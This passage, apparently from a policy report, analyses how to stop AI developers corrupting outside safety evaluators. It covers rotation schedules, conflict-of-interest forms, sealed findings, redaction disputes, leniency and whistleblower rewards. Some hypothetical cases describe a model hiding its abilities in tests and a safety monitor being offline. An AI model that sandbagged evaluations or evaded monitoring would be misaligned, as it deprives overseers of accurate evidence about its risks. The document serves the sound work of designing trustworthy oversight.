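| Qualified organisations | Chance that a particular incumbent returns | Chance that at least one of the two returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 83% |
| 8 | 25% | 46% |
| 20 | 10% | 19% |

If two evaluators serve at a time from a pool of four, barring incumbents from the next draw would make the rotation predictable. The other two would be certain to serve next and the first two would be certain to return after them, so the developer could plan for both pairs.

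Some security measures would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Reuters reported that one idea under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This might protect trade secrets, but an organisation of METR's size could be unavailable to every other developer until its term ended.

Short terms also waste time. If a new team needs three months to learn a developer's systems, it would spend half of a six-month term learning, but only a sixth of an 18-month term. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's first assignment at OpenAI is for six people over four months. That may be enough for people who already know the company's models to answer a defined set of questions, but general oversight is harder. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level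 access to assess AI risks*, thinks a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with a leading developer's internal documents.

With so few evaluators, it makes sense to rotate organisations every year or two instead of at every launch, and to change individual staff more often where the pool is very small.

### A workable schedule

For a panel of three organisations, the appointing body could set terms of 18 months and replace one member every six months. To stagger the changes, the first three members would serve 12, 18 and 24 months.

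| Handover at the end of month | Seat that changes | New member shadows the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | First | Months 10 to 12 |
| 18 | Second | Months 16 to 18 |
| 24 | Third | Months 22 to 24 |
| 30 | First again | Months 28 to 30 |

During the three months of overlap, the new member has full access but no vote. Paying two organisations for that time adds about a sixth to the cost of each term. The new member should repeat a few of the outgoing member's tests before reading its conclusions or meeting its staff socially, because the handover could otherwise also pass on a corrupt arrangement.

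An organisation that leaves should wait at least 18 months before returning. With nine qualified organisations, four would be eligible at each draw, but with six, only one would be, and everyone could predict who came next. If the pool is that small, the appointing body could keep the same organisation and rotate its people. For example, it could replace two members of a six-person team every six months, so that nobody stays longer than 18 months.

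The schedule also needs a waiting period before evaluators can work for the developer. Rotation makes this more important, because people whose term is ending may be looking for their next job. A reasonable starting point would be 12 months for everyone on the team and 24 months for those who signed the report, counted from their last report on that developer. The waiting period should also cover consulting and gifts of shares. No experiment has established the right length, but a longer wait makes a secret job offer worth less to the evaluator and gives others more time to discover a false report.

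Waiting periods will deter some good candidates, and METR already struggles to hire. The appointing body could offset this by paying departing staff part of their salary while they wait, or by finding them work at another evaluator. The developer should also promise not to hire them during that time. Courts in some places might not enforce such a promise, so a law would be safer than a contract.

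### How rotation fails

Evaluators can return to the same developer by joining a different organisation. Suppose an organisation's term ends, five of its six evaluators join a start-up, and the start-up is chosen to replace the organisation. The developer is then still dealing with mostly the same people. Term limits should therefore apply to individuals as well as organisations, and include time spent as subcontractors.

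A developer that controls when evaluators rotate can replace a critic a week before a damaging report is due, claiming to want a "fresh perspective", or extend the term of an evaluator it likes. Fixed dates prevent this, but they let a developer answer questions slowly until a strict evaluator's term runs out. The appointing body should be able to keep a departing evaluator on to finish an open investigation, and the developer should have no say in that decision.

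Auditors may also change how hard they work near the end of their term. Florio describes the argument that they will work harder because a successor will check what they did, but also cites a study by Winn in which partners shifted effort away from planning and testing before they left. Promising to repeat some of departing evaluators' tests would give them more reason to be careful.

Rotation gives very little protection if the whole pool is complicit. If evaluators tell each other which developers keep their promises, a developer that cheats one of them loses the cooperation of all, so in the earlier example *n* goes back up from 0.5 to 5. Incoming evaluators also have less reason to expose their predecessors' false reports if they have signed similar ones elsewhere. Gujarat's old limit on repeat audits did not prevent false reports, because any firm that wanted work had a reason to be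 lenient. An appointing body that suspects the whole pool of AI evaluators is complicit would need to bring in someone from outside it, such as a university team that has never worked for a developer and doesn't expect to.

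## Publishing interests, votes and redactions

Outsiders learn little from a panel's verdict unless they know what ties its members have, how each member voted and what the developer removed from their reports. But some advisers become more biased after declaring a conflict of interest, and publishing votes lets a briber check that it got the vote it paid for.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until around the time of that announcement.

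A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, though not to a separate set Epoch AI was holding back for its own tests. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material.

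Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score but could not vouch for it without an independent test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This result does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December, probably ran with less computing power, and was tested on a different set of problems.

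OpenAI's access to the solutions mattered more to readers than its funding did. A company can pay for a test without seeing the answers, so readers could not have learned of that access from a note thanking OpenAI for its support. The mathematicians needed this information before they agreed to contribute, and readers needed it when they first saw the score. An appointing body should therefore refuse any evaluator whose contract forbids it to name its funders or say what they can see.

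### What to declare, to whom and when

Evaluators already have a common checklist of conflicts of interest in AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

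During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR told readers about the talks. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to any company whose product competes with one under review. A panellist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

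The form should also cover ties between evaluators, since members of a panel are supposed to check one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and that both organisations now assess OpenAI. Someone who relies on METR to challenge Transluce's findings would want to know about this tie, even though there is nothing improper about it.

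In such a small field, a body that excluded everyone with an entry on the form might have nobody left. It should use the form to decide who can vote, who can only advise and who has to leave. It could collect declarations on this timetable:

| When | What members declare | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Money, free computing, access, shares, jobs and consulting over the past four years; close relatives' interests; major donors' stakes in AI companies | The appointing body |
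| Before testing starts | Any tie that remains after screening | The other panel members |
| Within five working days | New job approaches, gifts, threats or offers to buy the organisation | The appointing body |
| With the report | The main ties, with sums in broad bands | The public |
| For two years afterwards | Jobs with the developer, new contracts and shares | The appointing body, which updates the public record |

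It is usually enough to publish, for example, that a close relative of one team member owns shares in the developer worth between $10,000 and $50,000, and that this member did not vote. The public doesn't need an evaluator's exact salary or the name of her sister's employer.

### When a declaration makes things worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects the person who discloses it. Some participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other participants acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and sent the guessers suggestions. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was high. Only half of the advisers with this conflict of interest worked with guessers who knew about it.

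Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who didn't know about it, and their advisers earned more.

There are two likely reasons. An adviser who expects others to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel freer to mislead people because she has warned them. An AI evaluator could likewise tell herself that readers can judge the report for themselves because its funder is named on the first page.

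Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, a choice that advisers in the coin experiment did not have. When advisers would have to disclose the conflict, more of them turned it down and gave less biased advice, because they preferred to have nothing to disclose.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A panel's chair should therefore announce members' conflicts for them, and colleagues should be able to weigh a conflicted member's findings without her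 present.

These laboratory studies used small payments, so they do not show how much a professional evaluator would exaggerate. They suggest that disclosure works best when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. An evaluator who learns a month before the draw that she will have to publish her shareholding has time to sell the shares, but if she learns this on the day the report comes out, she can only declare them.

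### How figure skating hid its judges' names

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the Russian figure skating pair Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze beat the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier by five judges to four. Many spectators thought the Canadians had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, told officials that the head of her federation, Didier Gailhaguet, had pressed her to vote for the Russians. In return, a Russian judge would supposedly support the French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew this account, and Gailhaguet denied it.

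Olympic officials gave the Canadians a second set of gold medals. The International Skating Union (ISU) suspended Le Gougne and Gailhaguet for three years. It had dealt with a similar scandal four years earlier, after a Canadian judge recorded a Ukrainian colleague discussing the order in which ice dancers should finish.

The ISU then stopped identifying which judge had given each published score, and had a computer choose at random whose scores would count. In theory this would stop judges from trading votes, because neither side could check that the other had kept the bargain. It also stopped journalists and fans from seeing which judges favoured their own countries.

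The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested the effect in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). He could no longer compare individual judges, so he compared skaters' results with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. The advantage from having such a judge includes both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from colleagues. Zitzewitz found that this advantage grew slightly after the reform.

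Anonymity may not have caused the increase, because the ISU changed its scoring rules at about the same time. The measure also combines vote trading with favouritism, so vote trading might have fallen while favouritism grew. But the result doesn't support the idea that hiding judges' names made the scores fairer.

An earlier paper by Zitzewitz, *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006), suggests that it also mattered who chose the judges. National federations chose the skating judges, and judges who favoured their own country were more likely to be picked for the Olympics. In ski jumping, where the international federation chose the judges, biased judges were less likely to be picked. Ski jumping judges also tended to compensate for a colleague's bias, while skating judges seemed to vote in blocs. A judge whose career depends on pleasing her federation will want to favour its skaters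 whether votes are public or anonymous, but the public can't catch her if they are anonymous.

The ISU's members voted in 2016 to put judges' names back on the scores. Two years later BuzzFeed News used the named scores to identify 16 judges who had consistently favoured skaters from their own countries. After the 2018 Olympics the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for biased scoring.

### Why secret votes rarely suit an AI panel

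Secret votes would prevent pivotal bribes, but votes are hard to keep secret on a small panel. If three members clear a system unanimously, everyone knows how each of them voted. If the vote is 2–1 to clear and each member was equally likely to dissent, there is a two-in-three chance that a member the developer bribed voted to clear. The member's questions during testing may then reveal which way they voted.

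The developer can also ask a member to prove how she voted, and a member with a copy of her ballot could photograph it. A secret ballot therefore protects the panel only if members cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to.

AI evaluators also have to explain their judgments. A skating judge can just give a score, but an evaluator who thinks a model is hiding its abilities has to describe the tests, and colleagues can usually recognise her work from the description. Secrecy would keep her reasons from the public and might not hide her identity from the developer.

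Publishing everything immediately is also risky, because the developer could read each member's draft, work out who was undecided and pressure that person before the vote.

### Sealing findings before the discussion

A compromise is to keep the findings secret while pressure could still change them and publish them afterwards. Each member writes down what it found before it hears from the others, so that any later change is visible. The procedure could go like this:

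1. Before testing, the appointing body fixes the questions and a deadline. One question might be whether the model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Members can answer yes, no or uncertain.
2. Members test separately. Each writes its answers, its main evidence and a list of the tests it planned but did not finish.
3. Each member lodges an encrypted copy with the appointing body. It also gives a notary a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so the appointing body can't secretly alter the finding later.
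4. Once all the files are in, the appointing body opens them together. Members discuss them, and the developer can correct factual errors in writing.
5. Each member votes. It lists every change from its sealed finding and gives the reason.
6. The appointing body publishes the verdict at once, along with any dissent about a serious danger. Six months later it publishes the sealed findings, the changes and the named votes.

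The notary should keep the codes secret until publication. If they were public from the start, a corrupt member could prove to the developer what she had lodged by showing it her file and letting it recompute the code.

Suppose a member's sealed finding is that a model hid its abilities in 12 of 50 tests. After the discussion, the member votes to clear the system and removes the 12 cases, so it has to explain why. Its reason might be that the developer showed a software fault had affected all 12, which anyone with access to the logs could check. But readers have grounds for suspicion if the member says only that it "reconsidered the balance of the evidence".

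Evaluators often have honest reasons for making changes in the developer's favour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes in a footnote that an earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant criticisms, while the final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. It explains that Anthropic had answered some of the points and METR had added others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, marks individual criticisms that METR dropped or softened because of information it received privately. A panel could use the same labels for its changes.

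Sealing will not expose members who agreed on a false finding before submitting it, or one who was bribed in the first week. But a bribed member must submit the false finding without knowing what the others found, and may be the only one who fails to report an obvious fault. If the developer wants to see the published vote before paying, the member must also trust it to pay after the six-month delay. Unsigned early dissents give weaker protection, because on a panel of three the developer can probably guess who wrote one.

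### Why developers want to redact reports

Some of what evaluators see would help criminals or competitors, so developers have legitimate reasons to keep it private. Anthropic gives computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive material. A rival that learned how a company had made its training twice as efficient could save months of work. Evaluators may also see customers' conversations, and customers who typed medical questions into a chatbot did not agree to let an evaluator publish them.

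*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold working jailbreaks and dangerous biological or chemical material. It also advises them to withhold some test questions, because developers might otherwise train later models on the answers. Evaluators can still publish how they built and checked a dangerous dataset. ISED's advice also varies by audience, so a trusted government institute might receive a jailbreak in full while the public gets only a general description.

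A trade secret may also be the best evidence of danger. For example, when METR studied how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly defended the redactions. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. A company that only wanted to protect its lead could make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the difference without seeing the redacted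 passages.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that the field is too young to rely on private judgement because it has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Readers know roughly what an accountant checked when she confirms that a company has $10 million in the bank, but when an evaluator confirms that a model is under control, other researchers may disagree about whether the tests could show this. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest summary leaves out evidence that other experts might have used to reach a different conclusion.

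### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. One proposal to prevent leaks was for the developer's employees to watch evaluators as they worked. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

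Anthropic announced three levels of access a week later, and Reuters reported that they come with different publication rights. OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. Apollo Research has explained its own terms in the most detail, in posts that Mowshowitz quotes. The table compares these terms.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | What it can redact | Can the evaluator object in public? |
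|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect, since it can refuse approval | No such right announced |
| Anthropic, second level | No | Confidential passages | Yes |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | No | Narrowly defined passages | Yes, without revealing what they contain |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not the conclusions, but it can block some statements by staff | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

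According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports. METR's study of research speed began earlier and gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information, so it would be unfair to judge these terms by that study. The third level may turn out to be more open.

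OpenAI can't redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

OpenAI limits whom Apollo may talk to. Under the most unusual term, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, the report must leave it out. Apollo can still write that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing an engineer's honest mistake,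 but it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented evidence.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot. The right is useful because readers who know that a report has gaps can lower their confidence in it, and because several unexplained refusals would look bad for OpenAI. But readers still wouldn't know whether the missing evidence would have changed their minds.

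The evaluators' own demands go further. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter on evaluators' independence, researchers asked for redactions to be time-limited and to protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also asked that evaluators be free to speak directly to a company's board and to publish their disagreements with one another. Publishing disagreements matters for collusion because a joint report that omits them can hide the dissent of the only honest member.

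### Judging a redaction nobody else can read

Readers can't assess a blacked-out passage, but an evaluator who has seen it can tell them whether it matters. METR has used four criteria since October 2025:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reason it gave in public is accurate.
- **Balance:** whether its legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing.
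- **Materiality:** whether the missing passage affects any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In March 2026 METR assessed five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also concerned operational security. It thought publishing any of the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to public understanding, though part of one could have been published with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on its conclusions.

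The criteria can also lead to changes. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to summarise hidden material about the differences between Anthropic's models, because the material was important to METR's opinion. Anthropic added an explanation of what it had shared with METR but kept the figures secret.

Counting redactions can be misleading, because a developer doesn't have to redact what it never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic report that had no redactions for METR to comment on. A form that recorded only the number of redactions would have shown zero, even though the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published them.

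Evaluators may also soften a report without redacting anything. After the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but Reuters reported that they also said they had considered, when drafting and redacting, the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry is understandable, but readers can't see the resulting edits as they can see redactions. To make such edits visible, the appointing body could keep the draft first sent to the developer and every change the developer requested.

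It could also appoint a neutral reader, such as a retired judge with technical help, to settle disputes over redactions. The developer would have ten working days to request each redaction and state its grounds. If the developer missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish. If the evaluator objected to a redaction, the neutral reader would see the passage and decide within another ten days. Redactions would lapse after a year unless the developer showed that the material was still sensitive. A working recipe for a weapon would stay secret for much longer, but a training method would not if three competitors had since described it publicly.

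### A disclosure form

All of this can fit on one page, as in the form below for Larkfield, the fictional nonprofit from the inventory of pressures, which has joined Northgate and Prism on a panel to evaluate a model called Heron. Several entries are worrying, but even an honest evaluator in a small field will often have some. A reader could see Larkfield's ties to the developer and to Prism, and that the developer has hidden one important piece of evidence.

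| Item | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | Fixed fee of $400,000 from the appointing body; nothing from the developer |
| Free computing | None; the appointing body bought $90,000 of credits at the normal price |
| Need for access | 80% of next year's planned work uses the developer's unreleased models; access guaranteed for 18 months |
| Major donors | One family gives 25% of the budget. It also owns 20% of Prism and has declared no stake in the developer |
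| Shares | Two staff own shares in the developer; neither worked on this evaluation |
| Jobs in the past four years | One team member left the developer 30 months ago. She ran tests but did not sign the report |
| Approaches during the work | The developer's recruiter wrote to one tester on 9 March. He declined and reported it the next day |
| Sealed finding, 30 March | Objects, for two reasons: Heron hid its abilities in 12 of 50 tests, and monitoring had gaps |
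| Changes after discussion | Withdrew the first reason after logs showed a software fault in all 12 tests; kept the second |
| Final vote | Objects. Northgate and Prism voted to clear, so the panel cleared Heron by 2–1 |
| Redactions | Developer requested six and withdrew one. Of the other five, three protect trade secrets, one prevents misuse and one protects a customer's privacy |
| Effect on conclusions | One trade-secret redaction hides how often the monitor was offline, which is central to the objection |
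| Disputed redactions | Larkfield objected to that one. The neutral reader upheld it for six months |
| Statements not confirmed | The developer declined to confirm one employee's statement about the monitor |
| Evidence never in the report | An internal staff survey, which Larkfield read but could not copy |

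## Getting insiders to report: immunity, rewards and protected channels

The Larkfield tester who heard from the developer's recruiter reported the message the next day, so it appears on Larkfield's disclosure form. If he had secretly accepted a job, he would have left that line blank, and the job would have become known only if he or a colleague told someone. Governments and appointing bodies can encourage people to report by waiving their punishment, paying them or keeping their identities secret.

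### Immunity for the first to confess

The complicit panel member from the earlier example would be $210,000 worse off reporting than staying silent. She values the truth at $120,000, faces a $200,000 penalty and $100,000 of retaliation, earns $50,000 from silence, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody else will expose the scheme.

Full immunity reduces her share of the penalty, *λ*, to zero. In thousands of dollars, the two sides of the reporting condition are then

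120 + (0.1 − 0) × 200 = 140, against 50 + 100 = 150

She still stays silent, but a $20,000 reward would now be enough to change her mind. Without immunity, the reward would have to be more than $210,000.

It also matters who else can get immunity. If everybody who confessed were immune, however late, she could safely wait for a colleague to go first. The penalty would drop out of her calculation and the left side would fall to 120. If only the first person to confess is immune, waiting is risky, and she reports as soon as

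120 + 200*q* > 150

She therefore reports once she thinks the chance of somebody else exposing the scheme, *q*, is above 15%. On a panel of five complicit members, *q* passes 15% if each of the other four has just a 4% chance of talking. Without immunity, she would stay silent even if she were certain that a colleague was about to confess.

Her colleagues are making the same calculation. If one member seems nervous, the others have more reason to report quickly, which makes everyone more nervous. Lawmakers offer immunity to the first reporter to start this race, but it may never start. While each member puts the risk at 10%, all stay silent, and nothing happens to change their estimates. An announcement that a second team will repeat part of the evaluation could be enough to start the race.

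The threshold is higher for a member who doesn't mind who exposes the scheme. As in the volunteer's dilemma, she has a reason to leave the reporting to a colleague, so she reports only once *q* is above 37.5%.

### What leniency did to cartels

The best evidence on immunity comes from cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. The US Justice Department has had a leniency policy since 1978, but at first officials decided each case as they saw fit, and about one company a year applied. In 1993 the department promised automatic immunity to the first company that came forward before an investigation began, and to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month.

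The auction house Christie's used the policy in 2000 to report that it had fixed commissions with its rival, Sotheby's. Christie's escaped prosecution, while Sotheby's paid a $45 million fine and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, went to prison. But the immunity did not cover lawsuits from customers, and each company paid $256 million to settle them. An evaluator who confessed to a false report could likewise escape prosecution and still face lawsuits from people harmed by the AI system it had evaluated.

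Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so a rise in confessions does not prove that there is less price-fixing. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins, then fall as fewer companies form cartels. He fitted a model of this pattern to 20 years of American cases and estimated that the 1993 leniency policy raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about undiscovered cartels.

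Europe's first leniency programme, which began in 1996, gave companies less certainty about what they would get for confessing. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that the programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear evidence that it made cartels less stable.

Cartel fines can run to hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies have a lot to gain from immunity. But immunity offers little to an evaluator who expects, at worst, to lose a contract. That evaluator would need a larger reward or better protection from retaliation to come forward.

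### Letting the person who paid go free

In some cases it makes more sense to spare the person who gave the bribe. Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed this in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe Should Be Treated as Legal* (2011) for "harassment bribes", which officials demand for something the payer is already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Giving such a bribe would be legal, the official would pay double the fine, and the giver would get the bribe back.

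Suppose an evaluator finds nothing wrong with a system but demands $50,000 before signing the clearance. If the law fines both sides $100,000, a developer that pays will keep quiet to avoid its own fine. Under Basu's proposal, the developer could pay, get its clearance and then report the evaluator, who would return the $50,000 and pay a $200,000 fine. An evaluator who foresaw this would not ask for the money.

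*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment and found that immunity for the giver could reduce corruption significantly, but that it worked less well when the giver had little to gain financially from reporting or when the official could retaliate. In the example, the developer gains nothing by reporting without the refund, and if the evaluator could retaliate in a way that cost the developer $60,000, even a full refund would not be worth claiming.

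Critics of Basu's proposal feared that making it legal to give a bribe would lead people to think bribery acceptable. India chose a narrower rule in 2018. It made giving a bribe an offence in its own right but exempted people who were compelled to pay, if they reported it within seven days.

Basu's proposal does not cover a developer that pays for a clearance its system hasn't earned, because the developer was never entitled to that clearance. The developer would also not want to report the deal and lose the clearance. For false clearances, it therefore makes more sense to offer immunity to the evaluator.

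### How immunity can hold a corrupt deal together

Immunity can also backfire. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2006) showed that leniency can help the parties to a bribe enforce their agreement. An evaluator who can report the deal without being punished can threaten to do so unless the developer pays what it promised.

The $50,000 that the complicit member gains from silence could be the remaining instalments of her bribe. If the developer stops paying, she no longer gives up that money by reporting, so the right side of the condition falls from 150 to 100. The table shows what she does under three policies.

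| Policy | Left side | Developer keeps paying (right side 150) | Developer stops paying (right side 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | −60 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Full immunity | 140 | Stays silent | Reports |
| Full immunity and a reward of 20 | 160 | Reports | Reports |

Without leniency, the developer can promise an evaluator a bribe and then not pay, because she will never report it. She might foresee this and refuse the bribe. With immunity alone, she could report the developer if it didn't pay, so it has to keep its promise and she can safely accept. This would also weaken the protection from rotation, since the developer would have to pay even an evaluator it never expected to meet again.

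The reward solves the problem because she would report even if the developer paid in full, so the developer could not buy her silence. An appointing body should therefore avoid offering immunity that falls just short of making people report. It should also deny immunity to the developer that offered the bribe. Otherwise, a developer that had paid in advance could demand the softened report by threatening to expose the evaluator.

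In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment where participants could fix prices together. Leniency deterred some cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. When participants who reported their cartel also got a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

### Paying people to report

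The US government already pays for information about fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a similar share of the money recovered.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblower rewards are often available, employees brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that money encourages people to report. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure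 or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

People who took part in the wrongdoing can sometimes also collect a reward for reporting it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American authorities how the bank had helped clients evade tax. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the IRS awarded him $104 million. Few people would follow his example if they could not count on the reward, so it helps to promise immunity and payment together and in advance.

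In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised against rewards, having found no evidence that the American payments increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried that people might make false reports for money.

The danger of false reports depends on the size of the reward and what a liar risks. Suppose a false accusation has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the reward is $20,000, lying earns $1,000 on average, and a penalty of about $1,100 for a failed lie would remove the financial incentive. If the reward is $30 million, lying earns $1.5 million on average, and the penalty would have to be about $1.6 million, which few evaluators could pay. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) similarly argue in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that larger rewards need tougher penalties for fraudulent reports and courts accurate enough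 to identify them, though they note that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes.

An appointing body should pay for a report only when other evidence, such as bank records or a deleted test result, confirms it. It should punish people for knowingly false reports, but never for honest mistakes. An evaluator might also encourage a developer to offer a bribe, planning to report it and collect the reward. Whoever proposed the scheme should therefore get neither immunity nor payment.

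### Complaints that wait for a match

Someone who fears retaliation might be willing to report if she knew she would not be the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to arrange this. A person gives a sealed complaint to a trusted intermediary, the escrow, which passes it on only if somebody else complains about the same wrongdoer. Until then, neither the wrongdoer nor the authorities know about the complaint. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used this kind of matching for reports of sexual assault.

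On a hypothetical panel of five, each member whom the developer has tried to bribe has a 10% chance of reporting the attempt openly, but a 40% chance of giving a complaint to an escrow that releases it when a second complaint arrives. The table compares the chances that the authorities hear about the attempt.

| Members the developer approached | Open reporting | Escrow that needs two complaints |
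|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |

The escrow works well against a developer that tries to bribe the whole panel, but it is useless if the developer approaches only one member, because that member's complaint is never matched. A developer that knows about the escrow also has a reason to stop after the first approach. The escrow can reduce this problem by letting each member choose what happens to an unmatched complaint, such as having it released the week before launch or deleted.

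The threshold should also be low. With a threshold of three matching complaints, the escrow would release them in only 32% of cases, even when the developer had approached all five members.

Anonymity can fail in several ways. If the developer approached only two members and the escrow releases two complaints, the developer knows who made them. If a complaint describes a private dinner, the developer can infer who wrote it from who attended. A corrupt member could also submit a false complaint to find out whether a colleague had already complained. If an investigation began the next day, she would know that one had. The escrow should therefore never tell members about a match, and before approaching anyone, investigators should wait or open several other inquiries at the same time.

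The reporting channel's operator is another weak point, because an employee could sell the complaints or a court could order their release. Encryption can help if two separate organisations each hold part of the key, so that neither can read a complaint alone.
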